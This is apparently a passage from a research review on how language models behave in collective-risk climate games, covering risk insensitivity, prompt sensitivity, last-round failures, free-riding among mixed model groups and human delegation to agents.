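Comparing the two versions suggests that this matters. In the first, the interval for completeness ran from −0.010 to 0.002, which excludes the current estimate of −0.023. The weakest-link game's coefficient for completeness changed even more, from +0.150 with 34 models to −0.096 with 41, although a change in the control variables may account for part of the reversal. These changes are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the games "robustly predict" performance.

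Kumar and colleagues point out that games use few tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. About twenty plays, with under 1,000 tokens of output, are enough for a stable average, while a typical run of the science task uses some 164,000. But a stable average can still measure the wrong thing. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), whose first release had to be corrected after a check against the raw responses, concludes that in game-based tests, valid measurement is harder than ranking models by ability.

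Changing how a model plays and checking whether its teamwork also changes is a more direct test than comparing different models. One such change, theory-of-mind prompting, moved the game scores slightly toward the Pareto end, but Kumar and colleagues found no clear benefit for the accuracy or quality of the reports and no significant change in how teams passed work to one another.

The method in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) had more success. Agents estimated their partners' warmth and competence from past interactions, which cut payoff losses in economic games by 45% to 77% and improved performance in more realistic team tasks by 3% to 29%. Performance in games and teamwork can therefore improve together, but this is not evidence that a model's average contribution to a climate pool predicts its teamwork.

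### What three measures hide

A group can be scored by its average contribution, its success rate, or the share of the best achievable payoff that it loses. The table shows three invented groups playing the ten-player game at a 50% risk. In the first, everyone contributes 1 token per round. In the second, everyone contributes 5. The third matches the first until the last round, when two players contribute nothing and the pool ends at 98. The last row adds a group that contributes nothing.

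| Group | Average contribution per round | Reached the target | Expected payoff per player | Share of best payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | Yes | 90 | 0% |
| Overpaying | 5.00 | Yes | 50 | 44% |
| Just short | 0.98 | No | 45.1 | 50% |
| Nobody pays | 0 | No | 50 | 44% |

The group that fell two tokens short lost half of what it could have kept, yet its average contribution is almost the same as that of the group that met the threshold exactly. On the scale with 1.25 as its benchmark, the exact group scores 0.20 and the group that fell short scores 0.22. If a model's groups raise 80 tokens in half of its games and 120 in the other half, its average is a perfect 1.00, but its success rate is only 50%.

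The success rate reflects this, but it is also perfect for the group that contributes too much. Huynh and colleagues found this problem in two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20, which reached the target in every game they played against copies of themselves. Averaged over all levels of risk, Gemini lost 21% of the best achievable payoff and Grok lost 80%.

Expected payoff lost is the best single measure of waste, but it doesn't show what caused the waste. The overpaying group loses exactly as much as the group that pays nothing, yet a designer would have to get the first group to pay less and the second to pay more to improve their results.

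All three measures also miss free-riding inside a successful group. Suppose five players contribute 2 tokens per round and the other five contribute nothing. The average is still 1.00, the group still reaches the target, and its members still keep 90 tokens on average, so every entry in the table matches that of the exact group. But half of the players have kept all 100 tokens, and the other half have covered their share. Finding the free-riders requires comparing each player's total contribution with the fair share of 10 tokens.

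Even with individual totals, play at one level of risk shows little about how a model decides. Kumar and colleagues ran their collective-risk game only at a 50% loss probability. A model that contributes one token per round plays this game perfectly, whether it accounts for the risk or only divides the target by the number of players and rounds.

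## Whether language models respond to the size of the risk

In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues varied the risk and kept everything else the same to test whether models take it into account. They used the rules of the 2008 game, with units of money in place of euros, and tested five models at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. Four of the five paid about the fair share of 20 units at every level above zero. A different set of four also paid when there was no risk.

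### Five models under the 2008 rules

The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. Huynh and colleagues chose the kind of model that a company might deploy in large numbers. They used versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 without a separate reasoning mode.

In these games, six copies of one model played together, an arrangement known as self-play. Every round, each copy received a fresh prompt with the rules, its remaining money and everything the six players had paid so far. It had no other memory of the game and had to add up the pool itself. The prompt calls the pool a "climate account" and says that the group "must" reach 120. It also suggests the equal split twice, by stating that the target means an average of 2 per player per round and by using an example player who pays 2 every round.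 It doesn't say what the player should try to achieve.

Each model played ten games at each level of risk. The table shows the average total that a player paid at five of the eleven levels, alongside what the students paid in 2008. The models' names are shortened.

| Risk | Best for the group | Students in 2008 | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen3 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
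| 10% | 0 | 12.2 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 31.9 |
| 50% | 0 or 20 | 15.4 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 33.6 |
| 90% | 20 | 19.7 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 38.2 |
| 100% | 20 | – | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 39.9 |

The students paid 7.5 euros more when the risk was 90% than when it was 10%. For every model except Grok 4.20, the average payment at positive risks below the 50% pivot was within 0.2 units of the average at 50% or above.

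This insensitivity hurts players at low risk and helps them at high risk. At 10%, the students could expect to keep 25.1 euros each, while no model's players could expect more than 20 units. At 90%, the students could expect 10.8 euros, less than the players of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna could expect. The insensitivity also matters for researchers who want models to stand in for people, as *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) proposes for another collective-risk game. With this prompt, none of the five models would have reproduced the human results at low risk.

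Huynh and colleagues also fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict each model's moves from the state of the game. It predicted 87% to 99% of them, and withholding the level of risk lowered its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. This is limited evidence that the models ignored the risk, because the tree could still use the player's previous move, which already reflects any earlier response to the risk.

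### Paying at zero risk

Strong caution or great concern for the others' savings could lead a model to pay the same amount at every risk from 10% to 100%, so equal payments across that range do not prove that it ignores the odds. Neither motive gives a reason to pay at zero risk, where everyone's money is already safe and a player always keeps more by paying nothing.

All 240 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 paid something in the games with no risk, but none of the 60 copies of GPT-5.6 Luna did. GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responds to whether there is any risk, but it pays as much when the risk is 10% as when it is 90%.

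The payments would be reasonable if the models treated reaching 120 as their task. The prompt says that the group must reach the target but does not say that players want money. A model that interpreted the prompt this way would pay at every level of risk, including zero, without miscalculating anything. The zero-risk test therefore shows that these four models were not simply trying to protect anyone's money in the game, but it does not show that they were unable to do so.

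### Three ways of losing money

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Success rate | Expected payoff per player | Share of best payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 | 80% |

The last three columns cover all eleven levels of risk. The best attainable payoff, opt(p), averages 25.5 units over these levels.

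A group can fall short of it in three ways. Below the pivot, it can pay for protection that costs more than it is worth. At any risk, it can keep paying after the pool has reached 120. And at or above the pivot, it can miss the target. Huynh and colleagues divide each model's total loss among the three:

| Model | Paying below the pivot | Paying past 120 | Missing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
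| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63% | 1% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | under 0.1% | 55% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 73% | 0% |

Of the 660 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players, 99.7% followed a fixed rule of paying exactly 2 units in each of the ten rounds. This rule is optimal when the risk is at or above the pivot, but it loses each player 20 units when the risk is zero.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a perfect success rate, but its average payoff of 20 units was no better than the average for a group that never contributed, and the other four models did worse than such a group. Without contributions, the expected payoff would fall from 40 units at zero risk to nothing at 100%, averaging 20 over the risk levels tested. The tie depends on the even spacing of those levels. The fair-share rule would be clearly better than never contributing if most real risks were above 50%, and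 clearly worse if most were below.

Grok 4.20 also reached the target in every game, but its players kept only 5 units on average. Its pools typically passed 120 in the seventh round, and each player then paid another 13 units even though the target had already been met. At a 100% risk, its players paid 39.9 of their 40 units and kept 0.1. In the 40 games at risks from 60% to 90%, 93% of Grok 4.20's groups and all of Qwen3-235B's did worse than if nobody had paid. Grok 4.20 reached the target in all of those games and Qwen3-235B in none, so a ranking based on success rate alone would have put them at opposite ends.

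### Failing in the last round

Qwen3-235B reached the target in 2 of its 110 games. In the first nine rounds, its players contributed 2 units in 99% of their decisions, which usually brought the pool to 108, exactly on track to reach the target. In the tenth round, 95% of its players contributed nothing. If every player had repeated its ninth-round contribution, all 110 groups would have succeeded.

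Even at a 10% risk, the six copies made a collective mistake by stopping, since 2 more units from each would have reached the threshold. But the group was 12 units short and each copy could contribute at most 4, so a copy that expected the other five to stop did better to stop as well.

Whether Qwen3-235B stops contributing seems to depend on the round number and not on how much is in the pool. Across all of Huynh and colleagues' games with the original prompt, including those with other partners, 93% of its players contributed nothing in the last round when their 2 units were needed, and the same share did so when the others' fair shares would have been enough. In a linear public-goods game, a self-interested player should hold back at the end, and human contributions decline over the rounds. Qwen3-235B may be carrying over behaviour from that better-known game to one where the last contribution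 matters most, but this is a guess.

GPT-5.6 Luna's failures had a different cause. It missed the target in 23 of its 100 games with a positive risk, and in all 23 the group was on or ahead of schedule after nine rounds. Being ahead made failure more likely. Groups succeeded 92% of the time when the pool stood at exactly 108 and 2 units were needed from every player, but only 27% of the time when it stood between 110 and 118.

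When the pool holds 110 units, five payments of 2 are enough to reach the threshold, so each of the six players can skip the last payment and expect the others to make up the difference. Because all six are copies of the same model reading the same history, too many of them skip at once. Across all games with the original prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna's players skipped the last payment 53% of the time when the others could reach the threshold without it, and 2% of the time when they could not. If each player independently had a 53% chance of skipping, a group at 110 would succeed about one time in twelve.

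### Rewriting the prompt

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the hints at an equal split or the words "must", "disaster" and "climate" caused the flat payments. They deleted the hints in one version and used neutral wording in another. If either was the cause, removing it should lower the payments or make them more varied. They also tested two rewordings that kept every rule and hint, and a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Another version combined neutral wording with an opening paragraph telling the model that only its own final cash payoff matters to it. The table gives average payments at 10% and 90% risk combined.

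| Prompt | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen3 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| No hint | 21.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Rewording 1 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 31.8 |
| Rewording 2 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Temperature zero | 21.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 35.1 |
| Neutral wording | 21.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| Own payoff stated | 20.0 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 37.7 |

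The hint had mainly held payments down, and no model paid less on average without it. When it was removed, Qwen3-235B's payments nearly doubled and its groups went from never reaching the target to reaching it in all 30 games, but it overpaid so heavily that its expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 units. Nearly all of Grok 4.20's players paid the maximum in every round. The hint made little difference to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, since 97% of its players still paid exactly 2 units in every round without it.

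Ordinary rewording of the prompt left the averages of the first four models almost unchanged, but some of the failures depended on the exact prompt. The share of Qwen3-235B's players who paid nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across the prompts, and Grok 4.20's overpayment almost disappeared under the second rewording. Grok 4.20's apparent response to risk was also unreliable. It paid 6.2 units more at 90% risk than at 10% in the main experiment, and the difference was about the same at temperature zero, but it was only 1.9 units when Huynh and colleagues repeated the original prompt.

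The stated goal had a much larger effect, which is clearest when the risk levels are separate:

| Model | Neutral wording, 0% risk | Own payoff stated, 0% risk | Own payoff stated, 10% | Own payoff stated, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
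| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Most payments at zero risk remained when only the wording was made neutral, so neither the climate label nor the word "must" was their main cause. Once the prompt named a goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped paying at zero risk. They can evidently work out that paying is pointless there, but they acted on this only when given an explicit goal. Their payments still jumped to the fair share at 10% risk, the same on-or-off response that GPT-5.6 Luna had shown from the start.

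Under the changed prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. At 10% risk, 53 of its 60 players still paid something, but none of their groups reached the target. They could expect to keep about 29 units each, compared with about 20 under the original prompt and 36 if they had paid nothing. Qwen3-235B paid less at every risk level and never reached the target, so whatever it paid was wasted.

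Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal, and it did not tell the model to care about the group's total payoff. The change at zero risk might therefore come from having any clear goal or from having a selfish one. If it comes from the selfish goal, a designer could not stop agents from wasting money without also making them selfish.

### Correct answers and unchanged payments

To check whether the models were simply unable to calculate the odds, Huynh and colleagues repeated the original game at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, and questioned one player per group in the first, fifth and tenth rounds. They asked the questions in separate calls so that the answers could not influence the game. Eight of the ten questions concerned the rules, and the five models answered all 3,600 instances of these correctly. But the prompt contained the answers, so this shows only that the models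 could find them.

One of the other two questions was whether a player keeps more money on average by paying 2 units every round in a group that succeeds or by paying nothing throughout in a group that fails. Paying nothing leaves more when the risk is 10%, paying 2 units leaves more when it is 90%, and the two are equal at 50%.

| Model | Correct answers | Questioned player paid at 10% risk | Paid at 90% risk |
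|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46% | 32.8 | 34.4 |

The first three models mostly gave the right answer and changed it with the risk, but their payments did not change. Qwen3-235B answered all 90 times that paying nothing was better, which is right only at a 10% risk, yet it paid 18 units in every one of those games. It may have given that answer because it ignored the risk. When the last question asked what a player who pays nothing can expect to keep at a 10% risk, it nearly always answered 40, the amount kept if there is no disaster, instead of 36.

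An inability to compare the two plans cannot explain the flat payments of the three models that answered well. But their answers and payments conflict less than they may seem to. The question supplied both outcomes, whereas a player in the game has to predict what the others will do. A player could also agree that one plan pays more on average and still prefer the safer one. Huynh and colleagues also did not ask the question at zero risk, where a correct answer followed by a payment would have been hardest to explain.

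### Why the payments might be flat

The fair share may act as a focal point, an option players choose because it stands out. Dividing a target of 120 among six players over ten rounds gives 2 units per player per round, which is also the middle of the three options. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite arrived at this number without any hint, which fits the idea well. But a focal point explains the amount better than the decision to contribute, since zero stands out too. It also doesn't explain why Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed far more without the hint. Models also differ in how readily they adopt a suggested number. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, found that a pre-filled contribution strongly attracted some models in a threshold game and hardly affected others.

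A second possibility is that post-training encourages models to do their part unless told otherwise. In these later stages of training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred responses. Huynh and colleagues point to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which found that models cooperated more as the stakes rose in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where evolutionary theory predicts less cooperation.

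Comparisons of models before and after post-training give this idea little support. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of seven small open models in 200-round games. When players could see up to forty past rounds, the post-trained versions cooperated less on average than the originals. One of the games, like the collective-risk game, needed a minimum number of contributors. The original versions joined about 87% of the time whether success paid 40% or 5% more than staying out. The versions from the last training stage joined 85% of the time at the higher reward and 76% at the lower one. In these models, the flat response was therefore present before post-training, and post-training made them more sensitive to incentives. The effect of training on cooperation can also reverse within a single run. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a model trained on collective rewards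 contributed most to a public good at step 100, far less at step 150 and somewhat more again at step 200.

Strong risk aversion could still explain the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Luna under the original prompt, and of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when given a selfish goal. Under these conditions, all three pay nothing at zero risk and the fair share at 10%, as a player with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.85 or more would. However, GPT-5.6 Luna pays little at 10% under the selfish goal, which is evidence against a fixed, strong aversion to risk in that model. A cleaner test would use a disaster that destroyed only half of everyone's savings. A player who paid nothing would then end with 20 or 40 units, while paying the fair share would leave 20, so risk aversion could not justify the payment at any level of risk.

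Arithmetic errors cannot explain payments at zero risk, though they could explain some of the payments beyond 120, because the prompt did not show the running total. Players could also work out the total. When the pool had already reached 120 before the last round, 89% of Claude Haiku 4.5's players stopped paying, compared with 12% when it hadn't. Grok 4.20 kept paying in the same situation, but it paid about the fair share under the second rewording, which also did not show the total. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, small open models kept paying into a full pool even though their prompt showed the total.

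None of these explanations fits all five models. The evidence best supports a simpler description, in which asking a model to choose a payment triggers a habitual response whose size depends on the model and sometimes on the wording. On this account, a direct question or an explicit goal can lead the model to use calculations that don't affect its habitual response. Huynh and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since they recorded the models' choices and not the process that led to them.

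### Stronger models and other tests

Ten games per condition are enough to show that payments did not fall by 20 units at low risk, but too few to compare success rates closely, as in the 2008 experiment. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate ranged from 50% to 90% across the positive risk levels, and chance could produce most of that variation. All the prompts were in English, so the results might differ in other languages.

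The models were also much weaker than the best of late 2026. The versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 date from July and October 2025. Nobody seems to have published a test of the leading models in this game. The closest study is *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which frontier models played an idealised race to develop AI. The models adopted extreme policies and varied less than people did, and those that recalled the rules correctly could still be weak at calculating expected payoffs.

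Better reasoning might help at low risk, but its effect at high risk is hard to predict. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models free-ride in a linear public-goods game, where free-riding is always in a player's self-interest. This result therefore doesn't show whether the same models would contribute their fair share when a 90% risk made it worthwhile.

One other recent experiment varied the risk, using three open models of about 30 billion parameters. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) paired each model with a scripted partner and told it the partner's rule. The game lasted one to five rounds, each with its own threshold. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to its own money, the partner's money, inequality and the environment,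 while allowing for short-sighted planning, repetition and random lapses.

Without instructions about what to value, the models gave almost no weight to the partner's money in the games, although they had valued it about as much as their own in separate questions about dividing sums. Abels and colleagues point out that a selfish player can still protect the partner in a collective-risk game, because reaching the threshold saves both players' money. Their models looked more generous when questioned than when playing, whereas three of the models in the six-player game looked more calculating when questioned. In both experiments, answers outside the game did not reliably predict what a model would pay in it.

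## Whether artificial agents free-ride on their partners

Self-play cannot show whether a model exploits others, because exploitation requires a partner who behaves differently. A steady model might contribute 2 units every round whatever happens, while an opportunistic one contributes 2 until it sees its partners contributing more, and then stops. Six copies of either model would contribute 2 units each in all ten rounds and reach exactly 120, so their records would be identical. With five partners who each contribute 4 units every round, the steady model would contribute 20 units in total and the opportunistic one only 2.

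Self-play also does not reveal the opposite weakness of continuing to contribute when partners contribute nothing. Huynh and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments with the same five models, rules and original prompt. One placed a model among scripted partners, and the other mixed two models in a group.

### Five scripted partners

In the first experiment, one model played each game with five partners who all followed the same rule: always pay 0, always pay 2, always pay 4, or copy the group. Each model played ten games with each kind of partner at risks of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, for a total of 1,000 games across all models. The prompt included the partners' past payments but not the fact that they were following a script.

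The best response is the total contribution that earns the model most, given what its partners do. If its partners always pay 0, the model should pay nothing, because the 40 units it could contribute would not reach the threshold. If they always pay 4, it should also pay nothing, because their 200 units reach the threshold without it. If they always pay 2, they contribute 100 units and fall 20 short. The model should then pay the missing 20 when the risk of loss is above 50%, and nothing when it is below.

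Partners who copy the group pay 2 in the first round. After that they pay the allowed amount nearest to the average of what the other five players paid in the previous round. This rule never lets them reciprocate. Each copier averages the payments of the four other copiers, who each paid 2, and the model, which paid a. That average, (8 + a)/5, can only be 1.6, 2 or 2.4, so the nearest allowed amount is always 2. These partners therefore behave exactly like those who always pay 2, and the experiment does not show how the models treat partners who retaliate.

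The table gives the average total that each model paid, over all five risk levels:

| Partners | Best response | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen3 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 8.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| Always pay 2 | 0 below the pivot, 20 above | 21.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.1 | 29.9 |
| Always pay 4 | 0 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 20.4 | 32.9 |
| Copy the group | 0 below the pivot, 20 above | 21.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.1 | 30.0 |

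The models contributed something in every one of the 1,000 games. In 300 games the fair share of 20 was a best response, and the models played 186 of these perfectly. In the other 700 only a total of 0 was optimal, so they played none perfectly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the best record, with 60 perfect games out of a possible 60, but it achieved this by contributing its usual 2 units a round.

The count is a harsh test because a player has to see some payments before it can know what its partners are like, so the averages are more informative. GPT-5.6 Luna adapted most. With partners who always paid 4, it kept 35.5 of its 40 units on average, paying about as much in total as two ordinary payments of 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also paid less with these partners than with fair-sharers, but took longer to stop paying. This was free-riding in the sense of relying on others,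 but it hurt nobody because the partners would have paid 200 units anyway.

Qwen3-235B contributed the most when its partners contributed nothing, as if trying to make up for all five of them. At a 10% risk, this left it with an expected 8.8 units, while each partner could expect 36. When its partners always contributed 2 units per round, the group needed only Qwen3-235B's fair share to succeed. In 47 of 50 games, however, it contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the pool ended at 118, 2 units short of the threshold.

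Grok 4.20's total contribution depended mostly on its opening move, which it made before it could know anything about its partners. It opened with 4 units in 103 of its 200 games and with 2 in the rest, and then mostly repeated that amount. It contributed an average of 38.0 units per game when it opened with 4 and 23.3 when it opened with 2. The opening move accounts for 74% of the variation in its totals, and the kind of partner accounts for only 2%.

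For the other four models, the kind of partner explains 69% to 92% of the variation across the three scripts with fixed payments. The level of risk, alone or in combination with the kind of partner, explains at most 5%, whereas it would explain half for a player who always chose the best response. These models therefore responded to what their partners did, but only slightly to the level of risk.

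### Payments after the outcome is settled

A model playing with unfamiliar partners may have good reasons to contribute early, such as testing whether they will contribute too or encouraging them to. These reasons disappear once the outcome is settled, after which further contributions only reduce what the model keeps.

Partners who always pay 4 add 20 units a round, so the pool reaches 120 by the end of round 6 even if the model pays nothing. With partners who always pay 0, failure is certain after round 6, or after round 7 if the model paid the maximum in each of the first six rounds.

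| Average units paid per game | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen3 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners always pay 0: before settlement | 7.7 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Partners always pay 0: after settlement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Partners always pay 4: before settlement | 14.2 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Partners always pay 4: after settlement | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

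Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped contributing once the outcome was settled, so they must have tracked the pool well enough to detect this. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing in nearly every game. They may have failed to add up the pool, but no belief about their partners could justify these contributions.

### How one player made a reliable group fail

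In the second experiment, Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in each group. They tested all ten pairs of models, with one to five players from one model and the rest from the other, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Each combination played ten games, and 74% of the 1,500 games reached the target.

Of the 385 failures, 323 involved Qwen3-235B. Groups that mixed it with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 13 of 150 games, whereas groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite alone never failed. The next table shows how much difference a single player made.

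| Model | Six copies | Five copies and one Qwen3-235B | One copy and five Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

When a mixed group's pool stood at 108 before the last round, and so needed 2 units from every player, Qwen3-235B paid nothing in 92% of its decisions and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1%. If five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players pay 2 units every round, they contribute 100 in total. A Qwen3-235B player who skips only the last round adds 18, which leaves the pool at 118, 2 short of the threshold. At a 90% risk, each Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player then has an expected payoff of 2 units instead of a certain 20.

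Qwen3-235B pays less than its fair share and ends slightly ahead of its partners, with an expected 2.20 units to their 2. But free-riding succeeds only if somebody else covers the gap, and nothing in nine rounds of equal payments suggests that anyone will. Qwen3-235B also skips the last payment when playing with its own copies, so the simplest explanation is a habit tied to the final round, though its partners lose as much as they would to a deliberate free-rider.

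Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 survived the same partner because they usually contribute slightly more than they need to. This surplus counted as waste in self-play, but it was only about one unit per player and protected the group against one missing contribution. Grok 4.20 contributes so much extra that a single copy enabled a group with five Qwen3-235B players to reach the target in 25 of 30 games, at its own expense.

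Huynh and colleagues calculate that 298 of the 323 failed groups with Qwen3-235B would have reached the threshold of 120 if the model's players had paid 2 instead of nothing in the last round. This is only arithmetic on the recorded payments, but the other players could not have reacted to the change because no rounds remained.

### Paying less beside a generous partner

The other models could exploit Grok 4.20. The table shows how much they paid per player, by the number of Grok 4.20 players in the group. The last column shows when underpayment happened in groups that included Grok 4.20, counting every unit by which a payment fell below 2.

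| Model | Beside five of another model | Beside one Grok | Beside three | Beside five | Underpayment after the pool reached 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.8 | 19.5 | 17.9 | 14.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.1 | 18.7 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.7 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 72% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly did not free-ride on Grok 4.20, although they and a third model would count as free-riders if judged only by comparing their total contributions with the fair share. The two paid about their usual share until the pool reached 120 and then stopped. This saved them money and took nothing from Grok 4.20, which could have stopped too.

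GPT-5.6 Luna did free-ride. About two thirds of its underpayment came while the pool was still short, when other players had to make up the difference. In the groups it shared with Grok 4.20, each Luna player could expect to keep 14.5 units more than each Grok 4.20 player, the widest gap between any two models.

GPT-5.6 Luna also free-rode on a much less generous partner, Claude Haiku 4.5, with worse results. In groups with both models, it paid 3.0 units less per player and kept 2.7 more. Six GPT-5.6 Luna players succeeded in 78% of their games, but five of them with one Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 53%. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in self-play because its players tended to skip the last payment when the group was ahead of schedule. The same behaviour probably explains the mixed groups' lower success rate, since a partner who pays a little extra puts the group ahead, and then too many of the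 five skip at once.

A payoff-maximising player should also reduce its payments when its partner is generous, so GPT-5.6 Luna's free-riding and its relatively good record with the scripted partners may come from the same tendency. It is unclear from this evidence how deliberate the free-riding was. Huynh and colleagues did not control how much Grok 4.20 paid, so each side could influence the other, and they used only the original prompt, which states no goal.

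### People who send an agent to play for them

Whether others can rely on a person's agent may depend on which agent that person chose. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested this with the 2008 rules and a 90% risk. Their agents were short programs, not language models.

In one version, each of the six participants picked one of five agents before the game and could only watch afterwards. Three of the agents paid a fixed amount each round, which was 0, 2 or 4 units depending on the agent. A "reciprocal" agent paid only if the other five had contributed at least 10 units in the previous round, and a "compensator" paid only if they had contributed 10 or less. Participants saw letters instead of these names. All five agents stopped paying once the pool reached the target, so none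 could overpay indefinitely as Grok 4.20 did.

In another version, participants configured an agent themselves. They set its first payment, a threshold for the other players' total payments in the previous round, and how much the agent would pay when that total was above, equal to or below the threshold.

| Players | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six agents that people had picked | 15 | 87% |
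| Six agents that people had configured | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Only 8% of the agents people configured were pure free-riders that never paid anything, while 31% always paid 2 and 41% paid more when the others paid less. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a person who has handed over the decision cannot give in to temptation or stop paying out of anger at a free-rider.

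Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups of agents succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.20). Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

A larger experiment found no such benefit. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people in 115 groups of four for *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. The target was 80 units and the risk was 50%, which is this game's pivot. Some groups played directly. In the others, each person programmed an agent that responded to the other members' average payment and could switch to a second strategy once the pool reached a chosen level. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with agents succeeded, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played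 directly.

The gap came mainly from the version with five possible payments, from 0 to 4, where 91% of the groups that played directly succeeded and groups with agents succeeded significantly less often. When the only possible payments were 0, 2 and 4, success rates did not differ significantly, although the groups with agents paid more.

The agents were not selfish, since they made non-zero payments more often than people did, but they could not make a final correction when the pool was slightly short. In the three-payment version, their pools averaged 91.8 units in the first game and 79.9 in a second game that participants had not expected. An average close to 80 can still leave many groups short. People playing directly could watch the pool and adjust, so their totals ended much closer to the target.

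Failure also seemed to discourage delegators less than people who played directly. Delegators whose group had failed raised their contributions for the second game, while groups that had failed when playing directly tended to contribute less than groups that had succeeded. This comparison is uncertain because only seven groups had failed when playing directly.

The two experiments do not contradict each other, since they differ in risk, group size and agent design. Groups also gain much more from reaching the target at 90% risk than at the pivot.

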